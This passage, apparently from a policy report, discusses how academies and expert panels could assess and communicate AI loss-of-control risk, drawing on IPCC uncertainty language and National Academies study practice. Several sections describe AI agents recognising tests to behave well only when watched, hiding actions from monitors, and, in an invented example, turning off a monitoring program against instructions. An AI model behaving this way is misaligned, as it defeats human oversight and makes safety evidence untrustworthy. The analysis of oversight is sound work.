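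Mirror life is closer to the problem that Berg faced. The molecules in living things have a consistent handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of those molecules. Nobody has made one, but *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scientists fear it could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who helped write a report on the danger, told AAI, a society of immunologists, that an accidental escape could devastate the whole world (AAI, 2025).

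The National Academies held a workshop on mirror life at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and published the proceedings in 2026. Speakers discussed natural barriers that might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, and one called for research to narrow the gap between experts' assessments of the risk. The research organisation RAND went further in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which set out how the government could stop anyone from creating it.

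A workshop suits an early debate, but it doesn't give a government a finding to act on. Berg's committee also had little evidence, yet it still said which experiments should wait. The same approach could work for mirror life, because the dangerous step, building a living mirror cell, is easy to separate from useful research. Mirror versions of single molecules may make good drugs, according to BBC Science Focus, and scientists can study them without building a living cell.

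### Scenarios and conditional findings for AI

Misalignment is harder to assess than smoke or warming because no settled theory connects how a company trains an AI system to the goals the system ends up with. A committee could still copy the approach of the 1985 baseline. It might imagine a company that runs 1,000 AI agents to help develop its next model, lets them change code, and has staff check their work every eight hours. The committee would then ask what could go wrong and which safeguards would stop it, without predicting that any company will operate this way.

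A scenario can assume an answer to the question that divides the members. If the agents in it secretly want to escape, sceptics will object that the members disagree about whether agents would want that. The committee could run the scenario twice, once with agents that pursue their own goals and once with agents that are merely careless. Sceptics and worried members could both recommend a safeguard that works in both versions.

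The committee could also make conditional findings, for example about agents that can tell when someone is testing them. Suppose an agent passes 300 safety tests without misbehaving. If it can't recognise a test, this is strong evidence that it rarely misbehaves, since an agent that misbehaved 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of a clean record. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it could misbehave 10% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it and still have about the same chance of a clean record. If it recognises every test, the clean record is compatible with any rate of misbehaviour when it thinks nobody is testing it.

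Committee members could accept this reasoning even if they disagreed about whether today's agents recognise tests. From the finding, a government would also know to ask next for evidence of how often agents can tell a test from ordinary work.

### What can a committee put limits on?

The 1985 committee could set an upper limit on the amount of smoke because fires can't burn more fuel than a city contains. Some limits on AI are equally firm and can be calculated without a theory of the agents' goals. If each of the 1,000 agents takes one action a minute, they will take 480,000 actions between checks made every eight hours, or 60,000 between hourly checks.

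However, the number of actions is a poor measure of harm. More smoke generally means more cooling, but a single action, such as copying a model's files to an outside computer, could matter more than all the others. The limits also hold only while the restrictions on the agent work. Unlike the weakened bacteria of the 1970s, which did not try to escape the laboratory, OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems. A committee should therefore treat an agent's permissions as a safeguard that might fail, and trust only limits that the agent can't change, such as the number of chips in a building.

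Limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe would be much weaker. Carrier had measurements from real fires for some of his four quantities, but nobody has measured the steps that might lead to such a catastrophe. Agreement between two companies' tests would also mean less than agreement between two climate models, because nobody knows which properties different AI systems must share.

### Evidence that should change the advice

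Laboratory tests can show that a system is capable of some behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen in ordinary use. Researchers often design tests to provoke misbehaviour, which inflates the rate, though agents that recognise a test may misbehave less. Incidents outside the laboratory are more realistic, but companies can report only those they notice, and five reported incidents could come from a thousand uses or from ten million. A committee should ask companies for the number of uses as well as the number of incidents, and say so if a company can't provide the number of uses.

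Once members have written down what they would conclude from possible results, the report should name the results that would change its advice. Members might agree to worry less if agents behaved equally well in tests they demonstrably failed to recognise as tests, and to worry more if agents hid their actions from monitoring during everyday work. The report should also tie each result to a precaution. For example, the committee could advise companies not to let agents train new models without supervision until a monitoring system has passed a specified test.

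This would resemble the pause of 1974, except that Berg and his colleagues could postpone their own experiments. Few members of an academy's committee will control what an AI company does, so the committee would have to persuade competing companies, or a government that can regulate all of them.

Deciding when to relax the precautions would also be harder. Years of recombinant DNA work without the feared harm were reassuring because bacteria don't hide what they do. AI agents might, so a company's clean record might only mean that its monitoring is poor. The company could test its monitoring by having staff secretly plant 100 examples of forbidden behaviour in the agents' records. If the monitors catch only 20, the precautions should stay. If they catch 95, a year without incidents is meaningful evidence that the agents aren't misbehaving, at least in the ways the staff thought to test.

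## How should a report say what it does not know?

A committee that has worked through its scenarios still has to tell officials how sure it is of each finding. People understand everyday words such as "likely" differently, so the IPCC uses calibrated language, in which each fixed term stands for a stated range of probability or level of confidence. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules.

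### Two scales for two kinds of doubt

The likelihood scale describes how probable an event or outcome is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale describes how well founded a finding is, from "very low" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, but no formula determines the level, so two teams may reasonably assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement.

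Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance of rain tomorrow. One has studied satellite pictures, and the other only knows that it rarely rains in July. Both would call rain "very unlikely", but only the first should be highly confident in that judgment.

The rules discourage authors from giving a number they can't support. If they don't understand a process well or can't measure it, they should rate only the evidence and the level of agreement. If they know the direction of an effect or its rough size, they can usually add a confidence level. They should state how likely an event is only when their confidence is high or very high. For every rating, they should give a "traceable account" of how they reached it.

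Authors also may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If half of a committee thought an event nearly certain and the other half thought it nearly impossible, their average estimate would be about 50%, which none of them believes.

### The glaciers that were supposed to vanish by 2035

The IPCC had used earlier versions of these scales, and one of its mistakes helped bring about the new rules. In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, it wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF that was not peer-reviewed. After the error became public, the IPCC took more than a month to issue an official statement, and it did not say there whether it had made an error.

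In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the chairman of the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of 12 wrote the Council's review, *Climate change assessments* (2010).

The IPCC had kept every review comment and the authors' replies, so the committee could trace what went wrong. Six experts reviewed the first draft of the section without criticising it. In the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the glaciers could not both disappear by 2035 and shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The authors did not change the text and noted that they had "missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer cited research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers.

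Drafts of the whole 2007 assessment drew 90,000 comments. The InterAcademy Council recommended that review editors, who oversee the review of each chapter, list the most significant issues and that authors answer those in detail. This would save time, but an editor might have left out the comment about 100,000 square kilometres because it looked like a quibble. The Council therefore also wanted editors to look specifically for contradictions and missing references. It pointed out that the leaders of each report chose the review editors, so the review was not truly independent.

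The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors, and critics had questioned the chairman's work for energy companies. The Council did not investigate that work, but it recommended a rigorous policy for everyone directly involved in preparing the reports and suggested borrowing from the National Academies' rules. It also wanted the IPCC to consider how far authors would be reviewing their own research, which would be a common problem in a field as small as AI safety. In response, the IPCC set up a task group on conflicts of interest and drew up guidance for review editors and a protocol for dealing with errors.

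The Council's main criticism of the calibrated language was that authors had attached "high confidence" to claims that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be wrong. At the time, "high confidence" officially meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC had used it for a warning that climate change could cut harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries "by up to 50%" by 2020. There was little evidence for the warning, and a fall of 1% would have made it true. The IPCC had also expressed very high confidence that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change".

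Under such a system, authors get a better rating by making a weaker claim. An AI committee could state with very high confidence that AI agents might cause serious harm in some circumstances, but officials would learn nothing from that statement.

The Council recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and explaining where each probability came from. It also wanted authors to print numbers beside the likelihood words and, where practical, to use formal expert elicitation for key results. Mastrandrea and colleagues took the probabilities out of the confidence scale but didn't require numbers beside the likelihood words.

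### What readers think "very likely" means

The case for printing the numbers comes largely from experiments by the psychologist David Budescu. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the IPCC's authors had in mind. Some saw only the sentences, and some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. The rest saw a range of probabilities printed next to each term. These were the median estimates:

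| Term | Official meaning | Without numbers in the sentence | With numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing numbers in the sentences reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, while access to the table helped only a little. The results for the two "unlikely" terms may be worse than usual because half of the sentences using them contained double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent.

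A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, writes that people in all 25 samples interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that 27% of readers understood the terms correctly without numbers beside them, and 40% with numbers. Budescu told them that some people's opinions about the climate may have affected their answers. Strong opinions about AI could easily affect readers in the same way.

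Printing numbers also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages. This would help an international report on AI, because *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the official meanings than British readers' did.

N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told Verma and colleagues that the existing terms didn't need to change because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them. The experiments did test the public rather than officials with scientific advisers. But people who misunderstand a word usually don't know it, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood.

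Even the IPCC's authors don't follow its definitions of likelihood terms consistently. When Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked IPCC authors what probabilities they would attach to the terms, their ranges only partly matched the official ones (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*).

Budescu also proposes redefining the terms to fit ordinary usage. When his team tried this on the British and Australian responses, the share that matched the definitions rose from 26% to about 40%. If the IPCC made this change, readers could no longer easily compare its new reports with old ones. A first report on AI catastrophe would have no earlier reports to match, so its committee could choose definitions that people already use. It could also give a narrower range where the evidence allows, such as "likely (70–80%)".

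### Where calibrated language fails

Clearer definitions don't help if the judgement behind a word is poor. Readers may take "high confidence" for a measurement when it was the judgement of a few people in a meeting. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* criticises confidence statements for often relying on expert judgement rather than a process that others could repeat, and recommends basing them on systematic reviews of the research. Few questions about AI agents have enough comparable studies for a systematic review. A committee could still publish its traceable accounts, so that readers could see how much judgement went into each rating.

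Different groups also apply the scales differently. In 2007, one of the IPCC's three working groups relied mainly on likelihood, another on confidence, and the third only on ratings of evidence and agreement. The problem continued under the new rules. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, examined three later reports and interviewed people who had worked on two of them. One report author treated "very confident" and "very likely" as practically equivalent, while others thought they meant different things. Some left the uncertainty terms until the end of the writing, when they had little time.

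Janzwood also found that low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. One author explained that governments could fairly ask why scientists were reporting findings in which they had low confidence. For AI, the reason to report them is that the worst outcomes are often the least certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow low-confidence findings in areas of major concern if authors explain why they included them, and a committee on loss of control should use that exception.

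The likelihood scale is also too coarse for catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 200 chance of human extinction and a 1 in a million chance, although the first is 5,000 times as large. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret the same word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

Calibrated language is least useful when experts dispute the probability itself. Under the IPCC's rules, a committee divided between 0.1% and 20% should probably not choose a likelihood word, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has likewise declined to give a probability. The committee would be left with "limited evidence, low agreement". This is honest, but an official couldn't tell from it what the experts disagree about or whether the disagreement matters.

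### One claim written three ways

Suppose a committee must decide what to say about the claim that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions. Three companies show it records of 10,000 test runs in which agents had instructions not to turn off a monitoring program. The agents turned it off in 200 runs, and in 50 of those the agent had first written in its notes that this was forbidden. (These figures are invented.) The members agree on what happened but disagree about whether the agents acted knowingly.

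If the committee insisted on a single sentence that everyone could sign, it might write:

> AI agents do not always follow safety instructions.

The word "knowingly" was cut because some members would not accept it. An official who reads this sentence learns that a problem exists, but not how common it is or how it differs from an ordinary software fault. The official could cite the sentence to support either strict rules or doing nothing.

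In calibrated language, the committee could split the claim in two:

> Current training can produce agents that break explicit safety instructions (robust evidence, high agreement; very high confidence). Some of these agents do so knowingly (limited evidence, low agreement).

The official can now see which part is well established. The committee has not used a likelihood word because the first sentence is about what can happen, which the test runs have already shown. A likelihood word would suit a defined forecast, such as whether a particular company will report a similar case within a year. The second sentence has no confidence level because "knowingly" is ambiguous, and under the IPCC's rules, authors should not assign confidence to something ambiguous. But the official still doesn't know what the two sides think, and may take "limited evidence, low agreement" as permission to ignore the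 second sentence.

A fuller statement would give the evidence, the extent of agreement, the rival readings and what would change the committee's view:

> Current training can produce agents that break explicit safety instructions. In tests at three companies, agents turned off a monitoring program against instructions in 200 of 10,000 runs (2%). In 50 of those 200 runs, the agent had first written that this was forbidden. All members agree that the agents broke the rule, but they disagree about whether the agents in those 50 runs did so knowingly. Some think the agents understood the rule and put finishing the task first. Others think the agents misjudged which instruction took priority, or that the agents' notes do not show what caused their actions. Members would be more inclined to think the agents acted knowingly if agents hid the action only when it was forbidden, and less inclined if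 agents almost always left the monitor on once told that the rule came before the task.

With this version, the official can decide what to do now. On either reading, a written instruction is not enough to protect the monitoring program, so the government could require companies to put the program where agents can't reach it. The next step depends on which reading is right. If the agents misjudged their priorities, clearer instructions might solve most of the problem. If they understood the rule and broke it anyway, companies would probably have to change how they train agents and check whether the agents are hiding other violations. The official can ask for the two experiments that would help decide between these readings. Because the statement gives the source of the 2% figure, the official can also ask how often agents do this in everyday work.

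The third version is several times as long as the second, and few officials would read a report that treated 50 findings this way. The committee should save this format for findings where the disagreement affects a decision, and use calibrated language for the rest. In the summary, the committee should also keep the competing interpretations beside the finding, since many readers of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range missed a warning printed away from the table.

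## Can a careful report appear before it is out of date?

Any finding about how often AI agents turn off a monitoring program describes the models that were tested. By the time an academy has reviewed and published it, companies may have replaced those models with more capable ones.

A National Academies study usually takes six months to two years, which is long enough for a report on frontier AI to go out of date. According to the National Academies, the price varies because staff and sponsors agree on it separately for each study. *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough ceiling on the average. The National Research Council spent $189 million in 2025, and the Academies run hundreds of study committees. If at least 200 were at work that year, the average committee cost less than $950,000, even before subtracting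 the money that went to grants and fellowships.

### Where the time goes

The study behind the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) followed an executive order of 30 October 2023, in which President Biden called for an assessment of the subject. The sponsors briefed the committee almost eight months later, on 21 June 2024. The committee held three public meetings between August and October, and the Academies released the report on 14 March 2025 (Fuller 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*). By then President Trump had revoked the order.

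The process took sixteen and a half months. Nearly half of that passed before the sponsors briefed the committee, and the report came out about five months after the last public meeting. A slow start means the committee works on an older question, and a slow finish means the report also rests on older evidence.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI is changing. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an 18-month study would span five doublings, so models could manage tasks 32 times as long at the end as at the beginning. Progress was slower between 2019 and 2025, when the time horizon doubled about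 every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Length of study | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 18 months | 5.9-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 102-fold |

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time would still put the growth over 18 months between about 23-fold and 47-fold.

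But tasks 32 times as long are not necessarily 32 times as hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A committee should expect large changes during its study, but a 32-fold increase in task length is a poor guide to how much more useful or dangerous the models will be.

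A committee can also keep collecting test results while it works. If it stops five months before publication, the time horizon grows about 2.6-fold by the time the report appears. The committee could narrow the gap further by updating its table of test results during the review and asking reviewers to check only the new entries.

### What the biology report got right, and for how long

The committee on AI in the life sciences examined whether software trained on biological data could help someone cause an epidemic. It reached three findings about the tools available at the time:

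- They could design toxins, though the harm would probably be local.
- They could model a few features linked to how dangerous an existing virus or bacterium is, but poor data limited them.
- They could not design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no data that could train a tool to do so.

The third finding was the first to need qualifying. In September 2025, six months after the release, researchers reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. They had started from a known virus and most of their designs failed, so it is debatable whether this counts as designing a completely new one. The result has little bearing on the committee's more detailed conclusion, which was about viruses that could cause an epidemic and rested on how little biologists know about what makes a virus spread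 and cause disease. But a reader who remembered the finding only as "AI cannot design a virus" would have been out of date within months.

The committee's question also became outdated. The committee excluded general-purpose AI such as chatbots, except as a possible way to operate the specialised tools. Agents built on general-purpose models can now run biological design software and laboratory equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said users had got around its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic described the users as working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm. Even so, a government worried about such cases would find little help in a study of specialised tools.

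The committee expected its findings to become outdated, and this is the part of its work most worth copying. It recommended that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute develop an "if-then" strategy, which specifies how to respond to particular developments. For example, if researchers establish clear links between a virus's genes and how dangerous it is, the government should test whether AI can use those links. The National Academies explained that good data must exist before a model can be trained on it, so monitoring the data gives an earlier warning than testing finished models.

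Another of the committee's examples closely fits the events of September 2025. It says the government should assess the risk of weapons if an AI model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate. But the committee did not define "predictably", so if one design in twenty works, one official could decide that the condition has been met and another that it hasn't.

### Three authors and a family fund

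The Academies used a faster format for their June 2026 rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity, which had only three authors. A donation from the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund pays for the initiative that produced it, so no agency had to commission the work.

The review resembled that of a consensus study. Five outside experts commented on a draft, and another person checked that the authors had considered the comments. The reviewers did not see the final version and were not asked to endorse it. The larger compromise was that Bliss and two colleagues wrote the paper and alone answer for its content, so readers can't treat it as the agreed view of a balanced committee. One of the three, Paul England, is a former Microsoft engineer, and his past employer matters more than it would on a committee of 15.

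Bliss and colleagues also took advice from outsiders, including a Google employee. They name these advisers but do not record what each one said, whereas a consensus study would have had a public access file.

The authors considered a range of policy and research options rather than agreeing on recommendations, as a committee would. Galvin's summary covers people who use AI to attack or defend computer systems, but not agents that break into systems nobody told them to attack, as OpenAI's agents later did. A larger committee might have missed this danger too, but one with a few misalignment specialists would have been more likely to raise it.

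### Six weeks on greenhouse gases

In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which it had used to justify climate regulation. Nine days later, on 7 August, the Academies announced a review of the evidence, though no agency had asked for one. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that policymakers needed the best available science (Lowry, 2025, *National Academies Launch Fast-Track Review of Latest Evidence*). The Academies decided to fund the study themselves, which Inside Climate News' *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science* called a departure from their usual practice.

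The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) came out on 17 September, 41 days after the study was launched and five days before the EPA's public comment period closed. It concluded that the 2009 endangerment finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger. Two of the Academies' endowments paid for the study. Speakers at the release said this was meant to protect its independence, and noted that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to consider the Academies' input (Zhang, 2025, *National Academies Report Affirms Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*).

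The committee could work this fast because its question was narrow and the published literature was huge. It had to check what had changed since 2009, and it could draw on earlier assessments, more than 200 public comments and more than a dozen reviewers. An AI committee could match that speed if a government asked, for example, whether published tests support a particular claim about shutdown, but not if the committee first had to negotiate access to companies' records.

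The EPA repealed its finding anyway, but it dropped its attack on climate science from the final rule, according to E&E News' *House Republicans target National Academies climate report — again*. The Academies can't take all the credit, because more than 85 other scientists had contributed to a detailed rebuttal of the Energy Department report that the EPA had cited in its proposal.

The Energy Department's report was also quick. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors, all of whom had expressed scepticism about leading climate assessments. Two advocacy groups sued, alleging that the department had hidden the existence of the authors' group for months and chosen only one point of view. One of the authors, Judith Curry, replied that such disagreement is essential information for policymakers and that "consensus" had hidden it. Her argument would have been stronger if the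 department had put both sides on one committee, where each would have had to answer the other.

### What the opponents attacked

Political opponents focused on how the Academies' study began. The free-market think tank CEI (2025) asked who had requested it. James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation two weeks before the report appeared and objected that no government agency had authorised the study (House Oversight Committee, *Comer Investigates the National Academy of Sciences for Undermining the EPA*, 2025). In April 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) complained that the Academies had assembled their committee only a week after the EPA's announcement. Its chairman also criticised the "markedly compressed timeline".

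The Academies gave Comer nearly 1,500 pages of documents, which Comer (2026) cites in a letter as evidence that the study was biased from the start. The most damaging are emails between McNutt and Carol Cicerone, whose family name is on one of the endowments. Two days after the EPA's proposal, McNutt wrote that the EPA had relied on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". Cicerone supported using the fund for a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction". McNutt did not write the report, but the emails make it easy to claim that she and a donor had decided the study's conclusion in advance.

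Comer's letter also wrongly claims that the Academies called the evidence "beyond scientific dispute" when they announced the review. That announcement does not contain the phrase. The letter's footnote cites the press release of 17 September, which announced the finished report.

The Academies had also turned down a candidate for the committee because her work raised concerns about bias, then used her as a reviewer. This is defensible because reviewers don't decide the findings and strong critics are useful. But the Academies refused to hand over the documents explaining the decision or the minutes of closed meetings. The first of those meetings took place 13 days after the launch, so the usual 20 days for public comment on members had almost certainly not ended. Comer has threatened to compel the Academies to produce the papers. If he succeeds, members of future committees may be less frank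 in private, and the short timetable will have weakened the protection that closed deliberation gives them.

### When the government is the main customer

In July 2026 President Trump threatened the Academies with debarment, which would cut them off from new federal contracts, according to SEJ's *Trump Threatens National Academies With Debarment. Here’s What It Is* (2026). The greenhouse gas study was one grievance, and Republicans had also attacked a climate guide for judges and a report on linking extreme weather to climate change.

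By late 2025, the Academies had lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut their staff from 1,200 to 1,000. Zhang reports that spending on the National Research Council's own work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14% that year. These losses began before the threats, so they were not simply a punishment for the study. Randy Schekman, who chairs another Academies study, told Zhang that the leadership had kept a low profile to avoid provoking the administration, and that this "did nothing to limit the attacks on science". He also said that staff shortages had affected even privately funded work. A committee funded by an endowment can therefore still have too few staff to run it.

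A government might avoid asking about loss of control of AI because it wants companies to build faster, or because it fears an answer that would oblige it to act. An academy could wait to be asked, which carries no political risk for it but leaves the question unanswered. If it starts the study itself, it needs a funder, and both AI companies and foundations that campaign on AI safety have reasons to prefer a particular answer.

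A general endowment is the best source of funding if donors have no say in which studies it supports. The academy should not ask a donor to approve a particular study, as McNutt effectively did, or use the study in fundraising appeals until the report is out. Comer also objected to emails that told donors about the greenhouse gas study within a day of its launch. The academy should publish its reason for starting the study and write every message about it assuming that a hostile legislator will read the message aloud.

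A self-funded AI committee would find it harder to get evidence than the climate committee did. Climate research is mostly public, but government testers hold some of the best evidence on frontier AI, and a hostile administration could tell them not to cooperate. If Congress requested the report by law, that would help with access and answer the complaint that nobody had asked for it.

### Faster formats and what they give up

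| Format | How it saves time | Safeguard it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid expert consultation | A few authors write it | Balance and agreement across a committee |
| Fast-track study | A full committee reviews existing research | Time to check members, gather new evidence and write dissents |
| Standing committee | Members are ready before the question arrives | Choosing members to fit the question |
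| Regular updates | Authors revise only what has changed | Full review of every edition |
| Findings tied to triggers | The committee plans the response in advance | Fresh judgement when the time comes |

A standing committee would save much of the time that the life sciences study lost at the beginning. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members serve fixed terms, produced its first report in about three months. But a committee appointed to study monitoring may later be asked about weapons or economics, which its members may not understand. Members who meet the same officials year after year may also become reluctant to embarrass them. An academy could appoint a small permanent core, add specialists for each question, and recheck everyone's conflicts of interest each time.

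Regular updates suit facts that change quickly, such as test scores. METR revises a public page of time horizons, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a new model may not be measured for some time, or at all. Readers could mistake a missing entry for a lack of progress. Changing the test also makes old and new figures harder to compare. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it did not re-test the models from before 2023. An academy should keep some of the old tests in each new edition, and date every finding by its newest evidence rather than its publication date.

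Some findings hardly need updating. For example, if agents can recognise tests, a clean test record is weak evidence of safety, and that will still be true next year. A committee could put such findings through the full consensus procedure and leave current scores to a smaller group that reports every few months.

Triggers are the only format that can produce a response without another report, but they have to go off early enough to leave time for that response. Suppose a company's monitoring would fail against agents with a time horizon of 160 hours, and the government needs six months to respond. Time horizons now grow 3.2-fold in six months, so the trigger should be no higher than 50 hours. It should also allow for measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that one plausible error in estimating how long people take to do the tasks would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If true horizons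 could be that much longer than measured ones, the trigger should be about 22 hours.

A trigger that low could impose precautions months before anyone needs them, and companies would object. The committee could reduce this burden by making the first response a further test rather than a ban. When the measured horizon reached 22 hours, for example, companies would have to show that their monitoring still caught agents that tried to evade it. The committee should also name the version of the test that counts and the official who decides whether a model has reached the threshold, so that people don't argue over the word "predictably" again with every new model.

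## What have the first expert panels on frontier AI shown?

No academy has yet published a consensus study of loss of control, but three international expert groups have written about it. One produces a long yearly review of research, another is a UN panel that resembles an academy's standing committee, and the third drew up a list of research priorities. Each group handled the disagreement among experts differently.

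### A review that its own writers need not endorse

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. He and a team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over it, and the contributors' list identifies none of the writers as working for a frontier AI developer.

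Everyone else could only comment on the report. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, gave technical feedback. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he objected to its apocalyptic slant. The outside reviewers included two academies, the Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences.

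Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues name the companies but don't publish their comments. They say they used feedback "where appropriate", a weaker standard than the National Academies' rule that a committee must answer every comment.

Five organisations that reviewed the draft, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, also had someone on the writing team. The reviewers listed under "civil society" include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry.

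According to the disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. A consensus study, by contrast, represents the position of the whole institution. The advantage of the looser arrangement is that nobody has to weaken a claim to get everyone to agree to it. But readers can't tell whether Dietterich and Hinton both accept the chapter on loss of control.

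The first edition described the disagreement about loss of control in one sentence, which e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. This is better than "low but not negligible" because readers at least learn that there are three camps. The sentence leaves out how large each camp is and why they disagree, so an official could read "some" as a handful of people or as half the field.

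The second edition treats the pace of progress more usefully. Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow if data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Officials can watch for the causes given for the slowdown and the acceleration. Bengio and colleagues also drew on scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

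The later edition also dropped several subjects covered in the first, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. This probably made the review more useful to a ministry worried about catastrophe but less useful to other readers.

The chair's other roles have drawn criticism. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the secretariat with Mila, a Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, and that the first reason it gave was Bengio's position as chair. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a funding programme that pays for a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may follow its own rules, but objects that nobody has shown who checks the roles as a whole.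 This is a fair question in a small field, because a report that makes AI look dangerous could help almost any safety researcher win funding.

### The missing American nominee

The United States isn't on the list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, and the list gives no reason. The reason may be American opposition to international work on AI. The same month, the United States voted against the membership of the UN's panel on AI, and in September President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). But neither the vote nor the remark was about the Safety Report, so this is a guess.

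The US government's absence probably did little harm to the report's science, since researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write the text and the leading American developers reviewed it. But it did weaken the report's influence. American law covers most of the companies that build frontier AI, so the US government could do the most about the findings, yet it can also ignore them most easily. Governments find it harder to disown the IPCC's summary, because their own delegates approve it.

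### Forty experts and a "broad consensus"

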